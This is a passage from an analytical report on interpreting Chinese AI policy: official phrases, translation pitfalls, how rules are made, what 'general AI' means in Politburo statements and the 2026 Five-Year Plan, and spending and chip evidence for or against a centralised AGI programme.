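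In 2018 Xi said that China must ensure AI is "safe [or secure], reliable, and controllable", as translated in Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023). The next year an expert committee connected to the science ministry listed "secure/safe and controllable" among its eight principles for AI. The phrase has one mark of a tifa, since it came from the highest authority, but the committee left out "reliable", and officials should not drop words from a true tifa. On this evidence, Xi had given a general direction, but the wording was not yet fixed.

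### Watching who repeats it

Once a leader announces a tifa, officials are expected to show support by repeating it word for word, a practice called *biaotai*. An official who dislikes the policy can openly promote a different phrase, which has been very rare since Jiang's time, or can quietly avoid repeating the new one. If many senior officials don't repeat it, an outsider may infer that they disagree.

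Repeating an official phrase proves much less than leaving it out. A local official told the sociologist Xueguang Zhou that if a report on his work didn't mention the projects his superiors had assigned, it was "not a good report", however much else he had done. Party newspapers have complained for years about cadres who repeat the phrases and do nothing, and a senior editor at the People's Daily called this "false loyalty". For an official, repeating a phrase is close to "cheap talk", a term used for signals between states, while staying silent is risky and so tells an observer more.

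That is why the last step is to look for funding and rules. When the industry ministry repeated the Politburo's phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng*, for instance, the funding was for quite small projects.

### "Integrate development and security"

Wang traces one case in full. In 2002 Jiang declared development the party's first priority, and versions of his phrase appeared in every Party Congress report that followed. In 2014 Xi began trying to change this. In one speech he widened the meaning of national security to include the economy and society, and in that speech and two others he tried out new phrases that gave security the same weight as development, such as "equal emphasis on development and security".

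They didn't catch on. The Central Committee's 2015 communiqué and the 2016 five-year plan still put development first, and Xi himself used a modified version of Jiang's phrase at the 2017 congress. Then in 2020 the Central Committee adopted the phrase 统筹发展和安全 ("integrate development and security"), the next five-year plan included it, and Xi lectured the Politburo on giving the two equal emphasis. Wang counted the phrase in a database of Chinese newspapers. It appeared once in 2014, not at all in the next two years, between 40 and 54 times a year from 2017 to 2019, 655 times in 2020, and 1,594 times in 2021.

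Wang concludes that other leaders resisted Xi for six years and then came to agree with him. That is plausible, but the newspaper counts support it less than they seem to. Xi's 2014 phrases all differed from the one the party adopted, so the near absence of the final phrase before 2017 doesn't show that anyone was refusing to repeat the earlier ones. Perhaps Xi hadn't settled on his wording. The documents of 2015 and 2016 are better evidence, because their drafters had heard Xi's proposal and still kept the old order.

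The new phrase did not demote growth either. Xi again told the 2022 congress that development was the party's first priority. "Integrate" may have been a word both camps could accept. Zhao Shukai, who spent nearly forty years in policy research and drafting for the party and the cabinet, says in *Ghostwriters of Reform* (2025) that a serious test for any drafter is finding language that reconciles conflicting views within the leadership.

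AI officials therefore have to pursue both growth and security, and the phrase doesn't specify which takes priority when they conflict. In April 2023 the internet regulator published draft rules that would have required chatbots' training data and answers to be "true and accurate", which no developer could guarantee. Scholars, companies and officials publicly debated how to control content without crushing the industry. The final rules were significantly less restrictive, as Sheehan notes, although the official phrase had not changed.

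The leaders' view of their situation did change. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Chinese AI policy as cyclical, with heavy investment and little regulation from 2017 to early 2020, followed by a crackdown. It attributes the cycles mainly to the leaders' confidence in Chinese technology and to the state of the economy. These two factors had moved together since 2017, until DeepSeek's success restored the leaders' confidence while growth stayed weak. Carnegie thinks this makes Beijing's next move harder than ever to predict, and the phrase "integrate development and security" would fit either looser or tighter regulation.

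"Security" in this phrase is also very broad. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University, commenting on Chinese texts in *Chinese Assessments of AI*, finds that China's approach to new technology puts managing risk first, particularly risk to the regime. The danger may be only what a chatbot says about the party, as with the licensing of Baidu's ERNIE, so the phrase isn't evidence that Chinese leaders are thinking about losing control of AI.

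### Counting words, quoting professors, trusting translations

Wang thinks it is a mistake to judge a leader's priorities by how often he uses a word. In Wang's view, a phrase's importance depends on its place in party doctrine and on how many other people adopt it, and one speaker's word count measures neither. The Central Party School's own newspaper made the same complaint in 2012, out of concern that readers would think anything mentioned less often was unimportant. Many foreign analysts treated word counts as a measure of Xi's priorities after his report to the 2022 congress, which used 安全 ("security") 91 times, up from 54 in 2017. Global Voices' *Explaining the 20th Congress of the Communist Party of China* (2022) repeated the figures as a sign of a growing concern with security.

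Software makes the error worse. The China Media Project's *Buzzword Babble* (2022) examined the results of a search of the same report for *minzhu*, "democracy". Some hits refer to China's so-called democratic parties, which the Communist Party controls. One hit came from two other words, where the last character of "people" (人民) happened to stand next to the first character of "main" (主体), and together they spell "democracy".

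The people who counted uses of "security" may have been partly right. According to the Center for Strategic Translation, the 2022 report was the first to give state security its own section, a change that party readers notice. The Chinese scholar whose commentary makes this point concludes that security had never been so central to the party's long-term planning, though he has reason to welcome that change because the Ministry of State Security funds the research centre he directs. Pei (2022), in *Policy Continuity with Rhetorical Escalation*, judged that the passages on security mostly formalised what the government was already doing. Counting can't settle which of them is right, because the word would appear more often whether the report was setting a new priority or formalising an old one.

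Counting one phrase across many publications and years is much more reliable. The China Media Project's *Watchwords the life of the party* (2012) tracked "intra-party democracy" in the People's Daily from 1949 and found that its use peaked in 1956, the year Khrushchev denounced Stalin's personality cult. Wang's newspaper counts use the same method.

Another mistake is to treat a professor's views as the government's. Arcesati and Creemers discuss four translated texts about AI, from a vice minister, a ministry's research institute, a meeting of the State Council, and a journalism professor writing with a master's student. The professor and the student were by far the most pessimistic about American power, and warned of a world of AI "haves and have-nots". Both analysts are clear about who wrote what. But Creemers also says that the four texts together "sketch the parameters of China's approach",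 and someone citing that carelessly could present the professor and student's warning as Beijing's view.

Translation can mislead even careful readers. 安全 can mean "security" or "safety", so the same Chinese rule can sound in English like a measure against spies or a measure against dangerous machines. Wang's report has a subtler example. Jiang in 2002 and Xi in 2022 both called development the party's 第一要务. Wang translates this as "top priority" in the first case and "first priority" in the second, then uses "top priority" for a different Chinese expression that describes national security. Someone who read only the English could easily conclude that security had replaced development as the top priority. Readers can avoid this mistake by checking whether the Chinese characters changed.

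### How an idea becomes a rule

Some professors' ideas do end up in law. Sheehan describes Chinese AI regulation as a funnel with four layers. First, something happens, such as the release of ChatGPT. Xi's priorities and party ideology then determine what kind of problem it is. Scholars, companies and journalists argue about solutions in what Sheehan calls the "world of ideas". Finally, the ministries and party bodies write the rule. Proposals often move back and forth between the layers.

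*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) follows two rules back to their origins. The first covers the algorithms that choose what people see online. In 2017 the party turned against Toutiao, a news app whose software picked stories for each reader and so weakened the party's control over the headlines. In 2020 a magazine article drawing on the work of Chinese sociologists caused a public outcry by showing how delivery companies' algorithms were pushing drivers into danger. That December the Central Committee called for measures on recommendation algorithms. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a draft by itself in August 2021, and by the end of the year three other agencies had signed the final version. It included protection for workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm, an issue unrelated to the party's original worry.

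The second rule began with alarm about deepfakes. The technology company Tencent promoted a milder term, "deep synthesis", and the regulators adopted it. They finished the rule in November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out, and were soon drafting another.

Sheehan found little sign that Xi took part in making the rules. State media did not credit Xi with directing them, as they often do with other policies, and the rules were less uncompromising than policies Xi has managed personally, such as zero-COVID. In Sheehan's account, Xi sets the direction and has the final say. So a Chinese scholar's proposal for a safety test for AI models is an early hint of what regulators might do. It becomes evidence of policy when a ministry drafts a rule based on it, and stronger evidence when other ministries sign the rule.

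The funnel may not work the same way for every decision about AI. Sheehan studied rules for products that the public uses, a subject on which Chinese experts have had unusual freedom to disagree. He notes that more sensitive subjects allow less debate. A decision to start a crash programme would be about as sensitive as any, and would probably leave few traces in law journals.

### Reading by machine

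Nobody can read all of China's policy documents, which run to millions once provinces and cities are included. In November 2026 Chang, Ang and Sun published *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment*, a test of whether software can tell how a later directive changes an earlier one. Experts labeled 1,000 pairs of paragraphs from Chinese policy documents, each pair containing an earlier and a later directive. They first decided whether both directives dealt with the same policy and, if so, whether the later one continued, broadened, narrowed or reversed the earlier one.

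Analysts ask separately whether the subject has changed and whether the policy has changed, because governments tend to change course under a different heading. China presented zero-COVID as epidemic control when it imposed the policy in 2020, then lifted it in 2022 citing economic growth and social stability. A reader who noticed only the change of subject might treat the documents announcing the two decisions as unrelated and miss the reversal.

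The task is hard even for people. Two experts who labelled the same 119 pairs agreed on 76 per cent of them, which is a score of 0.53 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5 and three other leading models of the time scored below 0.3 without special training, though much stronger models have come out since. A small open-weight model trained on the experts' labels scored 0.52, about as good as the experts.

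Chang and colleagues then ran the trained model on AI directives issued between 1980 and 2024. For the years under Xi, the model compared 65,311 pairs and classified 93 per cent as unrelated. It classified the rest as 3,109 continuations, 1,147 broadenings, 86 narrowings and 18 reversals. The researchers conclude that Chinese AI policy has not been the steady tightening that Western media often portray.

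The counts of 1,147 and 86 don't support that conclusion, because "broadening" includes stricter requirements and heavier obligations as well as more money and wider coverage. In the experts' examples, adding staffing rules for village waterworks counts as broadening, and exempting a steel mill from a special electricity price counts as narrowing. By the same logic, a new safety test for AI models and a new subsidy for building them would both count as broadening, so a ratio of thirteen to one could come from a government that is speeding up AI development or from one that is restricting it.

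The direction of change is also what the experts judged least reliably. When both thought that a policy had continued, broadened or narrowed, they agreed on which of the three in only 7 of 20 cases, about as often as if they had picked at random. The counts also give every pair equal weight, so a minor provincial notice counts as much as a State Council plan, and about 95 per cent of the pairs are provincial.

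The model classified 9.7 per cent of national pairs as changes of direction but only 1.6 per cent of provincial ones, which is consistent with the central government setting policy and the provinces mostly continuing it. Some provinces are much more active than others, with 15.5 per cent in Anhui and 0.5 per cent in Jilin, so a foreign reader can't assume that an ambitious AI plan from Anhui is typical.

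### Closed doors

All of these methods depend on what the party chooses to publish, but the real arguments take place in private. In 1986 a group of senior officials working on political reform spent two days debating which phrase should sum up their plan. Outsiders know this only because two participants described it later, one of them after nearly three decades. The closed debates may also be narrower now. Snape wrote in 2022 that party campaigns had made it harder to voice views that contradict the Central Committee's line, and that officials have to argue while appearing to agree with Xi.

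The method is also slow and works best in hindsight. Wang admits that nobody reading the newspapers in 2014 could have known that Xi's attempt to raise the status of security had stalled. This became clear only when the new phrase spread in 2020. As an example of his own errors, Wang cites an October 2022 Bloomberg article, which reported that Xi might drop the "development first" slogan at the coming congress. Xi kept it. Wang advises using these phrases to learn what the party has done and how it explains that to itself, and being very cautious about using them to predict what it will do.

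The hardest problem in reading official documents on AI is that a tifa doesn't have to be public. The party can circulate one only through internal channels, and the collection that Chang and colleagues searched excludes non-public party papers by design. If the Politburo had ordered a crash AI programme and told only the people who needed to know, the public documents might look just as they do now. A programme that needed every province's help would be much harder to keep out of the public documents.

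## What have China's plans and leaders said about general AI?

The term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) appears only briefly in China's central documents on AI. Its best-known uses are in a technical box in the 2017 national plan, one sentence from a 2023 Politburo meeting, and half a sentence in the Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030. Whether these passages commit China to building AGI depends on what the term means, which specialists dispute, and on who used it and in what context.

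### The 2017 plan and Xi's first session on AI

The State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan, released in July 2017, described AI as "a new focus of international competition" (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017) and aimed to build a "first-mover advantage" for China. One of its research goals concerned hybrid systems in which people and machines work together, though it sounds a lot like AGI because it involves learning and reflection that "approach or exceed human intelligence levels".

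The term "general AI" appears in a box that lists eight areas of basic theory. The entry on big data ends with 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论. DigiChina's translators rendered this as "data-driven common AI data models and theories", which would mean the goal was mathematics that many kinds of AI could share. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* instead has "general artificial intelligence mathematical models". The Chinese allows both readings because it doesn't mark whether "general" describes the intelligence or the models. Either way, if the drafters had thought of AGI as a national goal, they would probably have given it more than the end of one entry in a box.

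In October 2018 Xi Jinping chaired a Politburo study session on AI. He called AI a "key strategic lever" in global technological competition and urged scientists to enter its "uncharted zones", in Jamestown's translation. His most ambitious words, about transformative and disruptive breakthroughs in theory, methods, tools and systems, repeat a line of the 2017 plan almost exactly. The session therefore put Xi's authority behind the plan but added no new aim, and he didn't use the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (general AI).

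### One sentence from the Politburo

The official account of an April 2023 Politburo meeting, held five months after the release of ChatGPT, says that "importance should be attached to the development of general artificial intelligence" (translated by Heide in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*). In the same sentence, the Politburo called for an innovation ecosystem and attention to preventing risks. ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance* noted that this was apparently the first time the phrase had appeared in a statement attributed to Xi.

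Few Chinese policy texts rank above a Politburo statement, but the Politburo said very little about general AI. Its sentence on the subject comes directly after one about electric cars, charging stations and power grids. A reader would expect to find a promising industry mentioned there, but it would be a strange place to announce a project that would transform the balance of power.

Party newspapers usually explain such statements to officials. According to ChinaTalk's staged debate, a People's Daily article a couple of months later contrasted specialised AI with general-purpose AI, which can do many tasks, and described the latter as still in its "early stages". The debate's sceptic takes this as proof that the Politburo had nothing superhuman in mind. However, ChinaTalk calls the article an op-ed, and a signed article carries much less authority than an editorial. The state-run Economic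 Daily, which also quoted the Politburo's sentence, defined the term more ambitiously, as "an AI system with universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability" in Heide's translation. Since two official newspapers explained the same sentence so differently, the leadership had probably not fixed its meaning.

Within weeks, Beijing's city government published measures to promote the "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) sector", as the English version calls it (Beijing municipal government, 2023). The measures included work on "new paths" to general AI through robots and brain-inspired systems. They also listed uses such as medicine, finance, city administration and self-driving cars, none of which requires a machine that matches people at everything.

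### AGI or general-purpose AI?

Heide lists three English renderings of the Chinese term: artificial general intelligence, general artificial intelligence and general-purpose artificial intelligence. The Malaysian newspaper The Star used the first for the Politburo's sentence, in *AI to drive China's new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* (2023). Johanna Costigan, an independent writer who contributed to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), prefers "general-purpose". In her view, "general" in the Chinese term refers to the tool's uses, while American definitions of AGI usually emphasise humanlike intelligence.

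William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET think the Chinese term for general AI clearly means AGI. They told Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat that the researcher Pei Wang proposed the term for the same concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised as AGI. They also said their team had studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found the two terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. This is good evidence of what Chinese scientists mean by the term, but weaker evidence of what the Politburo means, because its members may have borrowed a scientific term to talk about ChatGPT.

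Officials do use the same adjective, 通用, in a modest sense. In June 2025 the industry ministry told its units to plan for both 通用大模型 and 行业专用大模型, which Jamestown translates as "general large models and industry-specific large models". "General" here means only that a model isn't built for one industry. Chinese scholars have to deal with the ambiguity too. In *论通用人工智能之"通"*, an essay on what "general" means in "general AI", Yan distinguishes AI that is general because it isn't confined to one field from AI that is general because it resembles human intelligence. The word's definition therefore can't settle what the Politburo meant.

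If the term in the Politburo's 2023 statement means AGI, then China's leaders endorsed the goal that OpenAI had already set itself, and an American could reasonably say they had entered the same race. If it means general-purpose AI, they endorsed the technology behind a popular new product, which is ordinary industrial policy. But the translation only bears on what the leaders want, and leaders who want AGI may still think it is thirty years away. American readers who see "AGI" in the translation can easily miss this, because the Americans who use the term most tend to think AGI is close.

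### 2025: "strongly oriented toward applications"

In February 2025 Gao Wen, a laboratory head who had once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the People's Daily that the world was in a "transitional phase from weak AI to strong AI". "Strong AI" is a much clearer term for human-level AI. ChinaTalk's believer quotes the article as race rhetoric. The article expressed Gao's own view, though it shows that the party's main newspaper would print such a view.

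Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the party's Central Science and Technology Commission and far outranks Gao, said in the same period that China "will not blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". ChinaTalk's believer dismisses this as diplomatic rhetoric meant to avoid alarming the Americans. That objection is fair, since Ding could say this whatever China intended. He also ruled out very little, since a country can compete hard and still describe its competition as restrained.

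In April 2025, Xi chaired a second Politburo study session on AI, the first since 2018. Jamestown emphasises his call to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage", and claims that he gave frontier breakthroughs and wide deployment equal weight. The official headline, in the translation of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), suggests a different emphasis. Its instructions to officials are to be self-reliant, to "Be Strongly Oriented Toward Applications", and to develop AI in an orderly way. Xi also asked for advances in basic theory, but the editors who summarised the session for the bureaucracy left that out of the headline.

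In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), which set numerical targets for adoption. New smart devices and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user, should reach a penetration rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The devices include phones, cars, household appliances and robots. The English translation mentions neither AGI nor general-purpose AI. Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* treats the policy as a way to make the economy more efficient as its resources shrink in the coming decades.

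The cabinet also asked for frontier research, including new model architectures, exploration of several technical paths at once, and breakthroughs in very large computing clusters. These requests appear in a later section of the opinions, on supporting capabilities, after the six fields in which officials are to put AI to use.

### Half a sentence in the Five-Year Plan

The national Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 contains the words 探索通用人工智能发展路径, or "explore development paths for general AI". They follow a clause that encourages work on AI agents, robots and other technologies. The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* noted that this was less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) called the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention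 AGI. That is correct only if the phrase in the 2017 box meant something other than AGI.

"AGI" is a more plausible translation here than it was in 2023. By 2026 Chinese companies had released many general-purpose models, so the planners had little need to explore paths to one, although the Chinese phrase could also mean exploring how to develop such models further. The drafters also almost certainly knew that people would read the term as AGI, since Beijing's city government had been translating it that way for nearly three years. Their wording is very close to the city's 2023 phrase, 探索通用人工智能新路径 ("explore new paths to general AI"). Perhaps the national planners had adopted a local ambition.

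"Explore" is a weak verb, though. For chips and other core technologies, the same plan calls for "decisive breakthroughs", as Paul Triolo of the Asia Society points out in the DigiChina forum. The line on general AI has no number, date or responsible ministry attached, so no official can be held responsible for missing the goal. The government's annual work report, presented the same month, didn't mention AGI. Costigan concludes that the goal was important enough to include in the five-year plan but not urgent enough for the one-year plan.

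Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 fits that conclusion. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) summarises the speech, in which he made proposals on innovation, security, respect for different cultures and global governance. He said that AI must always remain under human control, but none of the four proposals was about general AI.

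In November Fan Yaolin, a researcher at an industry ministry centre, published *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能* (范, 2026) ("What Kind of General AI Do We Need?") in the Guangming Daily. Fan put "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese term and argued that society needs generality it can govern rather than generality without limits. A signed essay isn't policy, but this one shows that a researcher inside the ministry's system now takes the official term to mean AGI.

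The ministries were busy with applications. *9部门联合部署"人工智能+城市治理"行动 "城市治理智能体"要来了* (央视网, 2026), from the state broadcaster's website, describes a programme that nine of them announced at the start of December to build "urban governance agents" by 2030. Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) reports that an industry ministry official promised early work the same week on brain-inspired AI and on world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings will behave. Some researchers see both as routes to AGI, but the official spoke mostly about factories, devices, chips and investment.

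### Two readings of the same documents

The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, argued in an October 2025 article that AGI is a "top-priority project" for the party, and that frontier research and wide deployment are two halves of one strategy. ChinaTalk's debate from early 2025 mostly favoured the sceptic, finding no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon and no centralised push to build it.

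The main weakness in Jamestown's case is that most of the people and bodies it quotes using the term rank below the central leadership. They include a research institute in Beijing, a competition in Inner Mongolia that drew more than 120 companies, a three-year plan in Anhui, a notice from Shanghai's government and the head of Alibaba. Local programmes can be an early hint of national policy, as Beijing's 2023 phrase may have been. The article also omits the Politburo's sentence of April 2023, which was the best central evidence for its thesis at the time. Shanghai's notice came a few days before Xi's April 2025 session, and Jamestown infers from this timing that the party now thought AGI attainable, but two events in one month aren't enough to support that conclusion.

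Jamestown tends to read general AI into central texts that don't mention it. The State Council wanted companies whose operations are "based on AI", which Jamestown paraphrases as "rooted in general intelligence". It calls the adoption rates for smart devices and agents "AGI-linked targets". It also says Xi's 2018 speech "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used". But if Xi's use of the term would have been evidence of such ambitions, his failure to use it must count at least slightly against them, which is the rule that Team B broke. The article also contradicts itself about the 2017 plan, quoting the term from the plan and then saying that policy in those years stopped short of using it.

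The "AI+" initiative's emphasis on applications shows what comes first for Chinese officials, but it doesn't show that they have no interest in AGI. The State Council asked for both applications and frontier research, and American laboratories that openly aim at AGI also sell products to offices. Jamestown is right on this point. ChinaTalk's sceptic, who jokes that "AI+" means AI plus "literally anything but AGI", wrongly implies that a government has to choose between the two.

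The sceptic also goes too far in concluding from the People's Daily article that "nobody in Zhongnanhai", the leaders' compound in Beijing, "is feeling the AGI". The article may show what officials were supposed to understand by the term, but it is poor evidence of what Politburo members privately expect. A technology in its early stages in 2023 could still have been advancing quickly.

ChinaTalk's conclusion about follow-through has held up better than Jamestown's. ChinaTalk wrote that it would treat a radical centralisation of resources, together with a new tone in public statements, as a sign of change. The change in tone so far amounts to half a sentence in the Five-Year Plan, while AI applications have gained numerical targets, pilot cities and the signatures of nine ministries. Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April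 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". The Five-Year Plan makes that claim a little too strong. The documents fit a leadership that wants research towards AGI to continue, hasn't set a date for it, and cares more in the meantime about what AI can do for the economy.

### Do the plans come true?

How much these plans matter depends on whether they predict what happens. The 2017 plan can be tested because it set targets for the size of the core AI industry: more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. Whether the industry met the 2020 target depends heavily on whose definition of the core industry one uses. But in July 2023 a vice minister put the figure at 500 billion yuan, as the China Securities Journal reported in *龙头企业集体亮相 AI创新成果百花齐放* (王, 2023), so by the government's own count the industry had passed the 2025 target early.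 According to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026), the industry minister later announced that the industry had exceeded 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, which would put it past the 2030 target five years early.

The official figures don't agree with each other, however.

| Year | One official figure (billion yuan) | Another official figure (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
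| 2024 | About 700, if Beijing's nearly 350 was half the national total | About 860, if the industry grew 40 per cent to reach 1,200 in 2025 |
| 2025 | More than 1,200, according to the industry minister | About 920, if it was to grow nearly 30 per cent to reach 1,200 in 2026 |

The 2024 figures are based on the Beijing municipal government's *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"* (2025) and China Daily's *AI industry surpasses 1.2t yuan in '25* (2026), which cites a research institute under the industry ministry. The lower figure for 2025 is based on a statement that the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) attributes to the National Bureau of Statistics. The definition of "core AI industry" evidently varies, and the officials who measure the industry work for the government that set the target. Still, even the lowest figure for 2025 is more than twice the plan's target.

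The planners were right that AI would become a big industry but mostly wrong about which kind of AI would make it one. Their eight areas of basic theory include swarm intelligence and quantum computing but not large language models, which drove the boom after 2022. The plan's most ambitious aim, to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, is much harder to measure than revenue, and companies can't achieve it just by selling more.

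The adoption targets in the "AI+" opinions may be just as easy to meet. AI-equipped phones and computers count as smart devices, and manufacturers shipped more than 100 million smart devices in the first half of 2026. China could reach 90 per cent adoption without any advance in what AI can do.

Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that the State Council issued in 2015, had a more mixed record. It covered ten industries, and its best-known target was for Chinese suppliers to provide 70 per cent of core components and materials by 2025. Chinese companies came to lead the world in electric cars and batteries but did not catch up in the most advanced chips. Martin Chorzempa, in the DigiChina forum, describes a 2026 plan that still aims to reduce dependence on the United States for key semiconductors and equipment. Government support worked much better where companies could learn by building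 more of a product than where they had to solve a very hard engineering problem. Building AGI looks more like the second kind of task, so even a firm order from the Politburo would be better evidence of what Chinese laboratories would attempt than of what they would achieve.

After the first Trump administration attacked Made in China 2025, Chinese officials largely stopped mentioning it, and the premier left it out of his 2019 work report, but the government kept supporting the same industries. That is a reason not to read too much into AGI's absence from the 2026 work report. However, support for chips remained visible in budgets, investment funds and new factories even when nobody mentioned the plan.

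## What do money, chips, research and organisation show?

In 1954 the economist Armen Alchian used share prices to work out that the fuel in the new hydrogen bomb was lithium. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, take from this the principle that important facts nobody can observe directly often leave traces in public data. A crash programme to reach AGI would leave several such traces. The state would gather its best chips into a few very large clusters under a single command, and keep paying for them even if they earned nothing. It would probably also recruit researchers into secret work and restrict what they published and where they travelled. A broad industrial policy instead spreads money across many companies and regions, which compete, advertise their results and try to make a profit.

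In early 2025 the evidence looked like industrial policy. The industry ministry's "AGI" projects planned data centres of 1,024 processors. The Bank of China offered 1 trillion yuan over five years, but this was for robots, new materials and biomanufacturing as well as AI models. Alibaba pledged 380 billion yuan over three years, but its yearly average was less than a quarter of what Amazon spent in 2024, according to figures in ChinaTalk's staged debate. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in The Wire China that year that they saw no sign of a major investment in a Manhattan-type project. The sums have grown a great deal since.

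### Spending

Company accounts are the best source on spending, because listed companies have to publish them regularly. Alibaba's pledge works out at about 32 billion yuan a quarter, and it spent 67.7 billion in the quarter to June 2026. The research firm Rhodium Group expects 13 listed Chinese companies to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, about double the 2025 figure, according to ChinaTechNews's *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). ByteDance, which created TikTok, isn't listed, so outsiders rely on leaks. One leak put its planned spending for 2026 at up to $70 billion, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*.

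The state's figures have changed much less. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that China was preparing a five-year, 2 trillion yuan plan for a national network of data centres, or roughly $60 billion a year. Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) pointed out that officials had given the same number in January 2025, as a projection of the total investment the network would attract.

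The Chinese companies are spending far more than AI earns them. Rhodium found that revenue from their AI laboratories would cover less than 8 per cent of their 2026 spending. American companies are doing much the same, so this gap alone doesn't show a crash programme. *中国云厂商资本开支转向智能算力* (2026), from the finance site JRJ, reports the investment bank Jefferies' comparison of the two countries' cloud companies. In the second quarter of 2026, capital spending was 176 per cent of cloud revenue at the Chinese companies and 130 per cent at the American ones, but over a full year the Chinese ratio was slightly lower. Chinese companies can also earn some of the money back indirectly, for instance through better advertising and shopping recommendations.

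| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Leading technology companies' capital spending in 2026, forecast by Moody's | $140–165 billion | More than $785 billion |
| Cloud companies' capital spending as a share of all sales, second quarter of 2026 | 25% | 33% |
| Cloud companies' capital spending as a share of cloud revenue, year to June 2026 | 111% | 119% |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $12.4 billion | $285.9 billion |
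| Data-centre capacity, end of 2025 | 28 gigawatts | 52 gigawatts |

The Moody's forecasts come from Caixin (2026). The Stanford AI Index figure for private investment probably understates China's total because it leaves out state funds. Even so, an analyst in Beijing who relied on spending alone would conclude that the United States was running the crash programme. A Caixin commentary from July 2026 attributed nearly half of American economic growth in the first quarter of that year to AI investment. An earlier Caixin commentary forecast that AI investment would add only about 0.3 percentage points to Chinese growth in 2026.

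A better test is whether the state pays to keep the largest clusters growing if investors lose patience and Alibaba and Tencent cut back. That would be a real sign of a crash programme. In the June quarter both companies spent more cash than their businesses brought in, and Tencent's share buybacks in the first half were a third lower than a year before. The analyst Pei Pei, in Huxiu's *阿里+腾讯，一个季度在AI上砸了1000亿* (2026), thinks the companies may reconsider their plans if AI revenue stops growing.

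Some state banks have started to help, but on a very small scale, with "token loans" based on how much computing a borrower uses. These loans are typically several million yuan, according to Caixin's *Chinese Banks Launch 'Token Loans' to Fund AI Firms* (2026). By comparison, sellers on the Chinese second-hand market have asked nearly $3 million (about 20 million yuan) for a single server with Nvidia's advanced chips.

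### A single command

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how an American government might take over AGI development. The government could use the Defense Production Act to control who gets chips, and could monopolise them to in effect stop anyone outside the project from training a frontier model. An outside observer would see rival laboratories lose their chips, or one body's name on the procurement notices for all the largest sites.

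Chinese government guidance funds, which channel state money into favoured industries, had commitments of 7.7 trillion yuan by the end of 2024. Beijing added a 60 billion yuan fund for AI in January 2025 and a 100 billion yuan venture fund less than a year later. But Leia Wang explains in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that the managers of national funds rarely choose companies themselves. The 100 billion yuan fund, for example, puts money into regional funds, which put it into smaller funds that private investors typically run.

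Each layer adds its own deadline. Local officials change posts every three to five years and want results they can show before they move. More than 80 per cent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals let investors demand their money back if the company misses a target, such as listing its shares by a set date. An investment horizon of 20 years has often shrunk to three to five years by the time the money reaches a company.

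Investors also rush to fund whatever Beijing has praised, so China had at least 130 large language models by mid-2023 and later more than 150 makers of humanoid robots. This system starts many companies quickly, but a government that wanted one AGI project would have to bypass most of it.

DeepSeek is a useful test, because a government planning such a project would want its best-known laboratory. Before the company's first funding round closed in June 2026, people speculated that the state's main chip fund would lead it. Liang Wenfeng instead put in around 20 billion yuan of his own, nearly half the total, and kept control, according to the South China Morning Post. The state did get a stake, and *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) lists the national AI fund among the investors. The party doesn't need shares to give a company orders, so the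 ownership figures are only moderate evidence that it has left DeepSeek alone.

The 2026 Five-Year Plan may matter more. It calls for national scheduling and monitoring of computing resources and raises the possibility of "ultra-large" clusters, according to ASPI Strategist's *China's plan to scale its way to AI dominance*. Contributors to the DigiChina forum read the plan as an attempt to stop local officials wasting money on unneeded data centres. The planners also want cheaper computing for small firms. But if the central government could see and schedule most of the country's chips, it could also direct them to a single project much faster than it can now.

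### Chips in one place

Satellites can photograph a very large cluster's building, cooling equipment and power lines, so the cluster is hard to hide, but national statistics can easily miss it. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly the scale American companies had reached by 2024, draws about 150 megawatts. That is about half of one per cent of China's data-centre capacity, so an analyst has to look at electricity use site by site. Spending totals don't help much either, because they don't show how many of the chips are in the same place.

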